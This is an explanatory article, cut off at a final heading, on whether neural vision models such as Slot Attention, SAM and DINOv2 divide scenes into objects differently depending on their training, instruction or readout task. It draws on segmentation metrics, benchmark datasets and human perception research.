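# Do vision models divide a scene into objects according to the task?

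## How vision models divide an image into objects

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input. Given a photograph of a woman sitting at a table with two mugs and a plate on it, the model can return the photograph with a different colour over the woman, each mug and the plate. Each coloured region is a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to one group. A segmentation is the division of the whole image into such groups.

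A network might divide the same photograph differently if it had a different task. Its engineers could have trained it to match photographs to captions rather than to rebuild them pixel by pixel, or a user could have typed "shirt" instead of clicking on the woman. The edges in the photograph might fix the grouping whatever the task, because any competent model will find the edges of a mug. Or the task might determine how the model uses those edges, including whether it groups the shirt and the woman as one object or two.

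Whether a model's masks depend on its task matters because people treat the masks as evidence about the model. An engineer whose model miscounts two mugs, for example, will check whether the masks show both in one colour. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) recommends roughly this use. It says that masks can help in "debugging and interpreting" a model's predictions and can reveal whether the model has specialised in unwanted ways, though more work is needed to establish how well they explain a prediction. The paper also describes the specialisation as "fully driven by the downstream task". If that is right, masks from a model trained for one task are weak evidence about the same architecture trained for another, and anyone who trusts a model because its masks looked sensible last month is assuming that nothing relevant about the task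 has changed.

Some systems also use masks as input. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut an object out along its mask, replace everything else with grey, and pass only the cut-out to a classifier, so that a misleading background cannot affect the answer. If the mask is bad, the classifier gets the wrong pixels.

### Patches, features and attention

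A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts this grid into small square patches. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels has N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image therefore has 196 patches (14 × 14) when P = 16 and 784 (28 × 28) when P = 8.

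Each 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a feature vector, the list of numbers that stands in for the patch from then on, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. A stack of layers follows. Every layer mixes information between patches and then transforms each patch's vector separately. Out comes one vector per patch again, except that the vector for a patch of mug handle now also carries information about the rest of the mug, the table and the woman. A network that turns an image into feature vectors in this way is an encoder. (Encoders built from convolutions, an older design, also produce a grid of feature vectors.)

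Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors in this design start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data. Nothing in the architecture favours connected regions. The patches also limit resolution. A mug handle ten pixels wide shares its patches with the table behind it, and a mask on a 14 × 14 grid has blocky or blurred edges when enlarged to the size of the photograph. The grid causes those edges, so they are not evidence of how the model groups things.

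The mixing between patches happens through attention, which is a weighted average. Say the network has to update a vector *s* with information from the patch vectors *x*₁ to *x*_N. One learned matrix turns *s* into a query *q*. Two others turn each patch vector *x*ₙ into a key *k*ₙ and a value *v*ₙ. The network compares the query with every key, converts the results into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights:

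$$a_n = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad u = \sum_{n} a_n v_n$$

*d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *u* is the result that goes into the update. If there were only three patches and their scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so *u* would consist mostly of the value from the highest-scoring patch. The weights form an attention map when drawn as brightness on the grid of patches. Every patch in a vision transformer supplies its own query, so each layer produces at least 196 such maps for the photograph above. Researchers disagree about how far any of these maps shows what the model relied on.

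A slot is also a vector that supplies a query, but it has no patch of its own. A slot-based model starts a handful of slots from random values and updates them over a few rounds of attention. Each slot is meant to end up representing one object. In Slot Attention, the algorithm of Locatello and colleagues, the weights on each patch add up to one across the slots, so the slots compete for each patch, and a larger weight for one leaves less for the others. Ideally, the photograph would have one slot for the woman, one for each mug, one for the plate, and one or more for the table and the wall.

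Slots come with two different pictures, and it is easy to confuse them. The attention map of a slot shows where its information came from. Many slot-based models also have a decoder, a network that rebuilds the image (or its features) from the slots. For each slot *k* the decoder proposes a reconstruction *ŷ*ₖ and a decoder mask *m*ₖ, and it adds the proposals up:

$$y = \sum_{k} m_k \odot \hat{y}_k, \qquad \sum_k m_k = 1 \ \text{at every location}$$

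The symbol ⊙ means multiplication at each location. The decoder mask is therefore the region that the decoder rebuilds from that slot, and it need not equal the attention map. Papers differ in which of the two they evaluate. Locatello and colleagues scored decoder masks for their image-reconstruction model, and attention maps for their model that predicts object properties, which has no such decoder. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) used decoder masks for a decoder that produces them, and the decoder's own attention over the slots for one that doesn't. All of these masks and attention maps are soft, with values between zero and one. Researchers usually make them hard by assigning each location to the slot with the largest value.

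### Three families of model

Segmentation models output masks because people trained them on masks. The best known is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Mintun, Ravi and colleagues presented in *Segment Anything* (2023). Its image encoder, a large vision transformer, processes the image once. A small prompt encoder converts a click, a box or a rough mask into vectors, and a light mask decoder combines these with the image features and outputs a mask. The image encoder finishes before any prompt arrives, so the model uses the same image features for every click, and a new click affects only the steps after the image encoder.

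A click on the striped shirt could mean the shirt or the woman. If SAM produced only one mask, it would average the valid masks and fit neither object. Its designers therefore had it produce three masks per prompt, each with a confidence score, and in training they corrected only the best of the three. They chose three because nested objects rarely go deeper than whole, part and subpart. The current generation, SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), also accepts words. It takes a short noun phrase or an example box and returns a mask for every matching object, so "mug" would give two masks here. Meta has since released SAM 3.1, which processes all the objects it tracks in a video together instead of one at a time.

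Object-centric models are trained without object masks and rely on a bottleneck, usually a set of slots, to produce objects. DINOSAUR, the model of Seitzer and colleagues, has the usual layout. An encoder turns the image into patch features, Slot Attention condenses these into slots, and a decoder tries to rebuild a target from the slots alone. The target is the set of patch features *h* from a pretrained transformer, and training minimises the squared error ‖*y* − *h*‖², where *y* is the decoder's output. This loss has no term for objects. Any groups that form do so because a few vectors can encode an image more efficiently when each one covers things that belong together.

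Researchers still have to choose the number of slots, which limits how finely the model can divide a scene. A model with seven slots cannot give each of thirty objects its own slot, however it is trained. For rendered scenes, Seitzer and colleagues used one slot for each object in the fullest possible scene, plus one for the background. For photographs with dozens of objects, they used seven slots because the model scored well and produced attractive pictures with that number.

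Pretrained transformers such as DINOv2 and CLIP output only feature vectors, not masks or slots. DINO, the method behind DINOv2, trains a "student" network to agree with a "teacher" network on differently altered views of the same image. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar features. If such a model groups patches into objects, the grouping is implicit, and a researcher needs a readout to extract it. A readout is a later component that uses the features without changing them. One example is the K-means clustering algorithm, which sorts patches into K groups by the similarity of their vectors. The researcher chooses K. Another is a probe, a small classifier that takes the features as input. The probe in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) takes the vectors of two patches and returns the probability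 that both lie on the same object.

Using a probe makes the results somewhat harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained theirs on human annotations, so its answers reflect the annotators' idea of an object as well as what the transformer learned. Answers about pairs of patches also don't by themselves give a segmentation. A probe could join patch 1 to patch 2 and patch 2 to patch 3 but keep 1 and 3 apart, and someone would then have to decide where the group ends.

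### How researchers score a segmentation

Two scores dominate this literature, and both compare a model's masks with masks from annotators or from the software that rendered the scene. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, works on pairs of pixels. The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs on which two segmentations agree, either because both put the two pixels in one group or because both separate them. The colours of the masks play no role. The trouble is that even a random segmentation agrees with the annotators on many pairs, and how many depends on the number and size of the groups. The adjustment removes what chance would give, and the survey *Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) has it in its shortest form:

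$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \text{expected RI}}{\text{maximum RI} - \text{expected RI}}$$

For the calculation, let *a*ᵢ be the number of pixels in the annotators' group *i*, *b*ⱼ the number in the model's group *j*, *n*ᵢⱼ the number that the two groups share, and *n* the total. The number of pairs among *m* pixels is $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$. The full formula, as in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021), is then

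$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Identical segmentations have an ARI of 1, random ones score 0 on average, and scores can be negative. For example, suppose an image has six pixels, three of a mug and three of a plate, and a model puts two mug pixels in one group and the other four pixels in another. The model's segmentation matches the correct one on 10 of 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.67. Both segmentations group the same 4 pairs together, *E* is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

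FG-ARI is the same calculation restricted to foreground pixels, meaning those that belong to an annotated object. It is the usual score for slot-based models, and it has well-known flaws. *GLASS* (2024), a paper on a slot-based model, criticizes FG-ARI for ignoring the background and the shape of the predicted masks. For example, a mug mask that extends far over the table is not penalized, because the table pixels do not count.

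The other score starts from intersection over union, or IoU, which is the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Mean best overlap, or mBO, takes each annotated object, finds the predicted mask with the highest IoU, and averages these best values over the objects:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{mBO} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j\,\mathrm{IoU}(A_i,B_j)$$

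*M* is the number of annotated objects, excluding the background. In the six-pixel example, the mug scores 2/3 and the plate 3/4, so mBO is 0.71. The same segmentation had an ARI of 0.32, so mBO and ARI scores are not directly comparable.

Since mBO counts pixels where a mask extends beyond its object, it catches some errors that FG-ARI misses. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, constructed failure cases to compare the scores. When one slot covers the entire image, they report an FG-ARI of 1.0 and an mBO of 0.147. (This FG-ARI is possible only if the foreground is a single object. With two objects, the formula gives 0.) When the model breaks the foreground into pieces but segments the background well, plain ARI is still 0.939, while mBO is 0.381. But mBO is less sensitive to errors in the background. When the background is split into many spurious pieces,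 mBO stays at 0.77, while ARI falls to 0.31.

A high score means agreement with one particular set of masks. If the annotators traced the woman as a single object and the model separates her shirt, the model loses points for a division that many people would accept. Seitzer and colleagues compute mBO twice on photographs with category labels, once against a mask per object and once against a mask per category. Comparing the two scores indicates whether a model tends to separate the two mugs or merge them as "mug".

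Two models can also reach the same FG-ARI by making different mistakes, so equal scores cannot show that training left the segmentation unchanged. However, the ARI formula is symmetric and works on any two segmentations of the same image. Researchers can therefore test whether a new training objective moved the boundaries by computing the ARI directly between the two models' masks, without annotations.

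### The datasets

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from four collections of images. Some are rendered, and their object masks are exact because the software records which object produced each pixel. The others are photographs, with masks drawn by people.

- **CLEVR** contains rendered scenes of up to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders, in eight colours and two materials. CLEVR6 is the subset with at most six objects.
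- **MOVi** is a family of rendered videos. MOVi-C and MOVi-E place realistic 3D scans of about 1,000 objects on detailed backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.
- **COCO** consists of everyday photographs, about 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation in the 2017 edition, with masks for objects of 80 categories.
- **ADE20K** consists of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes in which annotators labelled nearly every region, background included, and for some objects the parts as well.

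## Whether a scene has one correct division into objects

In a photograph of a table next to a stack of three chairs, an annotator could reasonably mark four objects (the table and each chair) or two (the table and the stack). Someone has to choose one of these divisions before computing an ARI or mBO score. If only one division is correct, a model whose masks change with its task must be wrong some of the time, but if both are correct, the change may be what a good model should produce.

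### Objects as building blocks

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that both are right and that the task should decide between them. They ask what a representation of an object is for, leaving aside what objects really are, and answer that it serves as a building block. For example, a system that has learned about chairs should be able to reuse that knowledge in any room.

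A good building block is modular, meaning self-contained and usable in many contexts. A unit is easier to reuse if it contains little information, but one part of it should also help to predict the rest. The best compromises form a Pareto front, where improving on one count means getting worse on the other, and Greff and colleagues regard every division on that front as valid.

Greff and colleagues give the example of a picture of three balloons in front of a forest. Someone who sees half a balloon can guess the hidden half. But if a blank square covers a whole balloon, the best guess from the surrounding trees is more forest. Greff and colleagues call edges where prediction fails in this way "borders of predictability" and say that objects should follow them. A unit made of one balloon plus the forest around it would cross such a border, and it would be no use in a picture of a balloon over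 the sea.

Objects can also contain other objects. A house has a roof and walls, the walls have windows, and each of these can count as an object when someone needs that much detail. So one scene has many valid divisions, some finer than others, and which one is useful depends on the task. Someone carrying the chairs into another room benefits from treating the stack as one object. Someone counting them needs to treat the three chairs as separate objects, and someone repairing a chair probably needs to distinguish its legs and seat.

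Greff and colleagues say that representing every possible object at once is intractable. A page of text, for example, has more than 3,000 letters, as well as words and paragraphs. They also consider it undesirable, because most of these objects are useless in any given situation. The system therefore has to settle on one division, and top-down information should guide that choice. This information could be the task, a measure of how well the task is going, or a memory of a division that worked before.

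Greff and colleagues cite multistable figures, which a viewer can see in more than one way, as evidence that human vision works somewhat like this. A tiled floor, for example, can look like rows at one moment and columns at the next. The light reaching the eye stays the same, so the image alone can't determine the grouping. People can see several objects from one division at once, but not objects from two rival divisions. They can see an ambiguous sign as a B or as a 13, but not as both at once. Greff and colleagues consider this limit useful because it keeps incompatible divisions from mixing. A system that mixed them might count a stack of three chairs as four things, the stack plus each chair. The researchers propose that networks should also have several stable states, one for each division of the scene, with feedback moving the network from one state to another.

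Multistability doesn't establish that a task causes the switch between divisions, though, because the floor can seem to switch even for a viewer who has no task. The argument's premises that the valid divisions are equally good and that there are too many of them to keep can also be disputed.

### Things that move together

The case against parity comes from developmental psychology. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, studied infants because they lack models of most kinds of object, so that recognition does not yet cover up the process that divides the scene. She proposed four principles:

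- **Cohesion:** two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- **Boundedness:** two surface points lie on different objects only if no such path links them.
- **Rigidity:** people interpret objects as moving rigidly if such an interpretation exists.
- **No action at a distance:** people interpret separated objects as moving independently if such an interpretation exists.

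None of these principles involves a task. Spelke holds that they reflect basic constraints on how physical bodies move. If so, some divisions would be better than others for any creature that lives among such bodies. Infants also seem to use motion to perceive objects before they use appearance. In *Gestalt relations and object perception*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues report that infants do not appear to use similar colour and good form to tell where one object ends and an adjacent one begins. But when four-month-olds saw the two ends of a partly hidden object move together, their looking patterns suggested that they perceived one connected thing.

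Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, repeat a homely version of the criterion: grab some of it and pull, and whatever comes along is the object. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, turned this into a computation. Their model, SpelkeNet, learned from about 7,000 hours of video to predict how the points of an image will move, and it never saw a mask. To find an object, the researchers give the model a still image and a "virtual poke", a small arrow that fixes the motion at one point. The model then fills in a plausible motion everywhere else. They repeat this with *R* pokes in different directions at the same point and compute, for every location *u*,

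$$c(u) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \left\langle f^{(r)},\, d^{(r)}(u)\right\rangle$$

where *f* is the poke and *d*(*u*) the motion that the model expects at *u*. The product is large where *u* moves along with the poke and zero where *u* stays still. Motion in unrelated directions tends to cancel over many pokes. A threshold on *c* gives the mask.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested SpelkeNet on SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images in which each annotated region is something that moves as a unit. Given one point per object, SpelkeNet reached a mean IoU of 0.68, against 0.62 for SAM 2, the 2024 version of Segment Anything. Masks from thresholded DINOv2 attention maps reached at most 0.49. They report that SAM 2 often marks printed designs and other regions that do not move independently, while DINOv2 tends to merge objects of the same category.

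The result is different when the models have to find every object without being given a point. SAM 2 then recovers more of the annotated objects than SpelkeNet (average recall 0.62 against 0.46) and fits them more closely (mean IoU 0.68 against 0.57), but its precision is lower (0.11 against 0.35). It produces masks for many of the movable objects along with many other masks, so its weakness in this test is mostly in selecting which masks to keep.

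Movement-based masks also worked better for image editing. Venkatesh and colleagues had image-editing models move or rotate an object in a photograph, using a mask from either SAM or SpelkeNet to mark the object's pixels. With their own editing model, the overlap between the moved object and the correct result was 0.78 for SpelkeNet's masks and 0.63 for SAM's. SpelkeNet's masks also did better with three other editors. This is good evidence that these masks pick out the right units for moving things, but little evidence that they do so for reading the label on a bottle, where the printed design is the object of interest.

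Movement doesn't pick out a single division either. A pull on someone's hand may move the hand alone or the whole person, and SpelkeNet samples both outcomes. When the researchers poke the bottom object in a stack, the resulting mask includes everything it supports. A stack of chairs is therefore one object when the lowest chair is poked, but lifting the top chair picks out that chair alone. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to a successor model, where it also isolates parts that swing or slide, such as the lid of a laptop. On a benchmark of such parts, the successor scored a mean IoU of 0.41, against 0.29 for the better of two earlier methods.

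An earlier paper from this line of work, *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), recommends replacing all-or-none segments with estimates of how often two elements would move together across many possible events. On that view, the physical world determines how strongly each pair of elements is linked. Somebody still has to choose the threshold for grouping them, or choose which events to consider, and a task is one obvious basis for that choice. The physical criterion still rules out many groupings. For example, hardly any push would move a balloon together with the forest behind it and leave the other balloons still.

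SpelkeBench can't show how widely the criterion applies, because it includes only scenes in which it is fairly clear what moves together. It excludes sky and ground, as well as fixed things such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs, and keeps only images whose remaining regions fit the definition.

### Where people agree

People who outline the same photograph mostly agree, which suggests that the valid divisions of a scene don't differ wildly. *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* (Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues, 2001) collected people's segmentations of a wide variety of natural scenes and found different people's segmentations of the same image "highly consistent". Its measure of consistency allows for different levels of detail, so two people can count as agreeing even if one outlines a house and the other outlines its roof and windows.

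This supports a shared hierarchy more than a shared division. The people who agreed were also all outlining pictures for the same database, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would still have agreed if half of them had been given a different task, such as planning how to move the furniture.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the visual system groups an image before it brings in knowledge of objects. Zemel, Behrmann and a colleague, for example, argued for a bottom-up process, in which the visual system first groups the image using rules of thumb about low-level features and then recognizes objects. Vecera (1993) tested this in *Object Knowledge Influences Visual Image Segmentation* by flashing two overlapping, transparent block letters on a screen for a fifth of a second, with two small x's on them. Sixteen people had to say whether the x's were on the same shape or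 on different ones. They answered faster when the letters were upright than when the whole display was upside down, although the edges were the same in both cases.

Vecera and Farah (1997), in *Is visual image segmentation a bottom-up or an interactive process?*, ran two further experiments to rule out the possibility that people simply recognised upright letters faster and worked out the answer afterwards. They concluded that familiarity affects segmentation itself. Even so, the correct outlines of the letters were the same in both conditions, and knowledge helped people find them sooner. The experiment also varied what people knew while keeping their task the same.

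*Task set and instructions influence the weight of figural priors* (Ghose and Peterson, 2021) varied the task. Its displays had two regions with a shared border. Shading on one side made the surface appear to curve away at the border, a strong cue that this side is nearer. The outline of a familiar object, such as a guitar or a lamp, could lie on the same side or the other. In the third experiment, the same people judged which side looked "nearer" in some blocks of trials and which looked "shaped" in others.

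At first the task made no significant difference. After the researchers told participants that familiar objects might be present, people chose the shaded side 85% of the time in the "nearer" task and 76% in the "shaped" task when the cues conflicted. When the cues agreed, the tasks still didn't differ significantly. The instruction also strengthened the effect of outlines whose parts had been shuffled into unfamiliar shapes. Ghose and Peterson take this as a sign that people weren't just looking for familiar objects such as guitars and reporting them.

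Task and instructions can affect how people organise an image, by about nine percentage points in the condition most favourable to such an effect. Whatever they were asked, people followed the image cue most of the time. The border stayed in the same place, and participants decided only which side it belonged to. That counts as a change in grouping, but a much smaller one than going from seeing three chairs to seeing one stack.

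A two-stage picture fits these results fairly well. In Peters and Kriegeskorte's account, a first segmentation happens in parallel across the visual field and is largely isolated from conscious thought, so a horse whose middle is hidden can look absurdly long even to viewers who know it isn't. These first groupings are tentative, and current goals then influence which few become lasting object representations. Ghose and Peterson's instruction effect suggests that the first stage isn't completely isolated. *Figure-ground organization and object recognition processes* (1998) describes a computational model with no such isolation, in which stored object representations feed back into the decision about what is figure and what is ground.

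### Can one hierarchy serve every task?

An obvious reply to the chair example is that the model could form a fixed hierarchy of parts and wholes, with legs and seats inside chairs and chairs inside the stack, and use the task to select a level. The grouping would then be the same for the mover, the counter and the repairer, and only the selected level would differ.

This reply also weakens the premise that there are too many divisions to keep. Suppose a hierarchy covers 16 patches and splits every group in half until it reaches single patches. It contains 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 groups. A pair of patches can stay whole or split, which gives 2 divisions. A group of four can stay whole, or each of its halves can take either of its 2 forms, which gives 1 + 2² = 5. Eight patches have 1 + 5² = 26 divisions, and all sixteen have 1 + 26² = 677. A model could therefore store 31 groups and choose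 among 677 divisions. A hierarchy over *N* patches never needs more than 2*N* − 1 groups, or 391 for a 14 × 14 grid. A computer can easily store that many, but a model with seven slots cannot, and a person who can attend to only a few objects at a time may not be able to either.

But the hierarchy leaves out every division that crosses its branches. There are about 10 billion ways to divide 16 patches into groups, and nearly all of them are useless. The reply works as long as the hierarchy doesn't leave out any useful ones.

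Greff and colleagues use the test case of a page of text, which can be divided into lines or sentences. If the text is "The kettle boiled. Nobody noticed." and the first line ends after "Nobody", then the first line and the second sentence share that word, but each also contains words the other lacks. Two groups in a hierarchy must either nest or share nothing, so no single hierarchy can include both the line and the sentence. Both divisions are useful, since a typesetter needs the lines and a translator needs the sentences. The tiled floor is a visual example of the same conflict, because every row crosses every column.

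Greff and colleagues call such cases rare, for a reason that supports their opponents' view. If two divisions cross, their objects must cross borders of predictability and are therefore less cohesive, so modularity favours a single hierarchy. That seems right for chairs and houses. It is less convincing for text, because a line is highly predictable as a layout (same height, same spacing, straight baseline) and a sentence is highly predictable as language. Where the borders lie depends on what someone is trying to predict, so the task can influence the step that was supposed to be independent of it.

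Someone who wants to keep grouping fixed has two options. One is to store two hierarchies, one for layout and one for grammar, and have the task choose both the hierarchy and the level. This is sensible for text, because everyone knows in advance which two systems are involved, but less attractive if new tasks keep requiring new hierarchies. The other option is to fix only small pieces, here the words, and join them on demand. The words are then independent of the task, but the task still determines whether they are joined into lines or sentences.

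Ullman's *Visual Routines* proposed an arrangement of the latter sort for human vision in the 1980s. Early processing builds maps of basic properties, such as edges and their orientation, across the whole image in the same way regardless of what the viewer wants. Visual routines then run on these maps. Each routine is a sequence of simple operations assembled for the task, such as moving the focus of processing, tracing a contour or marking a place. For example, to test whether an x lies inside a closed curve, a routine can spread activity outwards from the x until edges stop it, then check whether the activity has reached the surroundings.

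The early maps held edges but not the region that fills up in this way, which the routine created. A reader could follow either a line of text or a sentence through the same words by running different routines on the same maps. So a system can have a fixed first stage, as Spelke's principles and the horse example would suggest, and still form some of its groups for a task. It would rarely need to do this for stacks of furniture, because a hierarchy of things that move together already contains the stack, the chairs and the legs, but it would have to for text and regular patterns.

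### Marking against one answer key

Most benchmarks have one set of masks per image, with no hierarchy or task. The stack of chairs shows how this affects the scores. Suppose the three chairs and the table each cover four patches, sixteen in all. The annotators mark four objects, while a model marks two, the stack and the table.

For the ARI, the annotators' groups contain 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of patches. The model's groups contain 66 + 6 = 72 pairs, including all 24 of the annotators' pairs. There are 120 pairs in total, so the chance term is 24 × 72 / 120 = 14.4, and the ARI is (24 − 14.4) / (48 − 14.4), or 0.29. For mBO, each chair overlaps best with the stack, at 4/12, and the table matches perfectly, so the average is 0.5.

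If someone removes the table, the model puts everything that remains into one group. Its ARI falls to 0, the score of a random division, and its mBO falls to 0.33. But the model has treated the chairs exactly as before, and its grouping is still right for a person who wants to carry them next door.

The scores also fail to rank this answer above a worse one. Suppose another model groups two of the chairs together and joins the third to the table. Nobody moving, counting or repairing furniture would want that division, yet its ARI is 0.44, compared with 0.29 for the sensible one, and its mBO is the same. Its ARI is higher because two groups of eight put fewer extra pairs together than one group of twelve.

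| Model's division | ARI, four-object key | mBO, four-object key | ARI, two-object key | mBO, two-object key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chair; table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Stack; table | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two chairs; third chair with table | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

A measure that allows differences in fineness, similar to that of Martin and colleagues, would count the stack as correct. But a measure that allowed all nesting would also accept the chair joined to the table, since each annotated object still lies wholly inside one of the model's groups. It would even accept a single mask over the whole photograph.

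Adding a second answer key works better. If the annotators also record the division into stack and table, and each model's higher ARI score counts, the first two models listed get 1.00 and the third gets 0.44. This takes one more set of masks for the chairs, but for a benchmark of ordinary photographs, someone would have to decide in advance which divisions count as valid, and therefore which tasks the masks are for.

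## What it means for a segmentation to depend on a task

Before writing answer keys for several tasks, we have to decide what counts as a task, because the word can mean several things for a vision model. Suppose a kitchen robot is looking at a woman, a plate and two mugs. Engineers trained its vision model to reconstruct images, its owner tells it to fetch a mug, and a small program counts the mugs in the masks the model outputs. All three are tasks, but the first applies during training, the second when the robot is used, and the third after the model has produced its masks. The masks could depend on one of these tasks and not on the others.

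It helps to write down everything that can change the result:

$$G = F(x;\ \theta, i, K, \varepsilon), \qquad \theta = T(O, D, K_0, \eta), \qquad y = R(G)$$

A model *F* divides an image *x* into groups *G* (slots and masks). The model has weights *θ*, *K* slots, a random start *ε* and an instruction *i*, though many models take no instruction. Training *T* produces the weights using an objective *O*, data *D*, and its own number of slots *K*₀ and random seed *η*. A readout *R* turns the groups into an answer *y*, such as a count.

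The number of slots used in training can affect how a model divides a scene even if that number is changed later. *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (2019) introduced IODINE, an early slot-based model that learns by reconstructing images. When trained with three or five slots on scenes of up to six objects, IODINE learned to put several objects into one slot, and it kept doing so when given more slots afterwards. When trained with seven slots, it could later handle scenes of nine objects with eleven slots.

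### Training, instruction and readout

A segmentation has *training dependence* if training the model with a different objective *O* or different data *D* would change it. Researchers can test for this by training one architecture twice, changing only *O* or *D*, and computing the ARI between the two models' masks. IODINE comes close to an example. It separated the objects in CLEVR, but after training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it grouped mostly by colour. This isn't a clean test because the test images changed along with the training data.

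Training runs also differ by chance. Over five seeds, IODINE's foreground ARI was 0.988 on CLEVR6 with almost no spread, but on a set of simple black-and-white shapes it averaged 0.648 with a standard deviation of 0.172. A gap of 0.1 between two objectives on those shapes would be weak evidence that the objectives caused it. *Object Representations as Fixed Points* (2022) trained one slot-based model with two ways of computing the gradient and found visibly different divisions of the same scenes. It concludes that current objectives do not determine which division a model will learn.

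*Instruction dependence* means that one trained model divides one image differently when *i* changes. For example, *OneFormer* (Jain, Li and colleagues, 2022) used human masks to train one model for three jobs at once. Along with the image, the model takes a sentence such as "the task is semantic". The semantic job requires one mask per category, so the two mugs share a mask. The instance job requires one mask per countable object and leaves out walls and floors. The panoptic job requires one mask per countable object and one per kind of background.

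Jain and colleagues then changed only the sentence and scored the output on ADE20K by panoptic quality, which measures out of 100 how well a model finds, outlines and labels segments. Changing "panoptic" to "instance" lowered the score on background regions from 50.2 to 1.5, but the score on countable objects only from 49.6 to 48.8. Changing "panoptic" to "semantic" left the background score at 50.2 and lowered the score on countable objects to 35.5, as one would expect if the model had merged neighbouring objects of the same category.

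With *readout dependence*, the groups stay the same and only the later component's answer changes. After training IODINE, its researchers trained a one-layer network to predict an object's colour, size, shape and position from its slot. Replacing that network with one that counts objects would leave the slots identical for a given random start. This is easy to check by changing *R* and confirming that *G* stays the same. If engineers also used the counting errors to adjust the slot model's weights, that would be training dependence.

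The readout matters more with pretrained transformers because it produces the masks. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used six methods to sort patch features from a frozen DINO encoder into six groups, with 196 patches for each PASCAL VOC photograph. The mBO against individual objects ranged from 19 out of 100 for the worst method to 38.3 for Slot Attention, with K-means at 30.5. All six methods used the same features, so a poor mask here may reflect the clustering rule more than DINO.

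One of the six methods was Slot Attention with every learned component removed, leaving only the competition between slots. It scored 37.4, nearly as high as the full version. This suggests that most of the grouping in such a model comes from the encoder's features. If so, the relevant training objective is mainly DINO's. Joy and colleagues tested only one encoder on one dataset, so this may not hold elsewhere.

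### Formation and selection

A model's masks can change with the instruction in two ways. In *formation*, the instruction changes where the model draws boundaries. In *selection*, the model forms the same groups as before but returns different ones. An engineer who wants to reuse masks for a new instruction needs to know which happened, because the old boundaries are still usable under selection.

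Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Shatter and Gather*, built a model that does selection only. It learned to find whatever a phrase describes from images paired with text, without masks. The model first forms slots from the image alone. A second attention step then uses the phrase to give each slot a relevance weight, and the final mask combines the slots' attention maps using those weights. Changing the phrase from "the woman" to "the mug on the left" changes the weights but not the slots.

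If a phrase covers several slots, the model joins them. The joined region is new, but all its edges were already edges of some slot, so joining whole groups is still selection. Because the maps are soft, this is not quite exact. Saying that a model selects is only meaningful once one has named the groups it selects from, because any mask is a union of patches and every model would otherwise count as selecting among patches.

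Other cases are harder to place. Yu, Darrell and Wang (2025), in *UnSAMv2*, modified SAM 2 so that a user gives a click plus a number *g* between 0.1 and 1. A low number returns a part and a high one the whole object. To get training examples without annotators, an algorithm cut each image into objects, built smaller parts inside each object by merging similar patches, and gave a mask of area *A* the value

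$$g = 0.1 + 0.9\cdot\frac{\sqrt{A}-\sqrt{A_{\min}}}{\sqrt{A_{\max}}-\sqrt{A_{\min}}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the masks in that hierarchy. If the smallest part of a chair covers 100 pixels, the seat 900 and the whole chair 2,500, the seat gets 0.55.

The original SAM 2 leaves the user to choose among its candidate masks, so selection happens at the last step. UnSAMv2 computes a single mask after it receives the number *g*, so it seems to form the mask rather than select it. But Yu and colleagues trained only the small decoder, on 6,000 images, and argue that this brings out a hierarchy already latent in SAM's features. If they are right, the boundaries were already there and *g* only determines which level is used. Looking at the masks can't fully settle the question. Masks that nest as *g* rises would be consistent with a fixed hierarchy, while masks that cross would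 be evidence against one.

### Comparing against a random start

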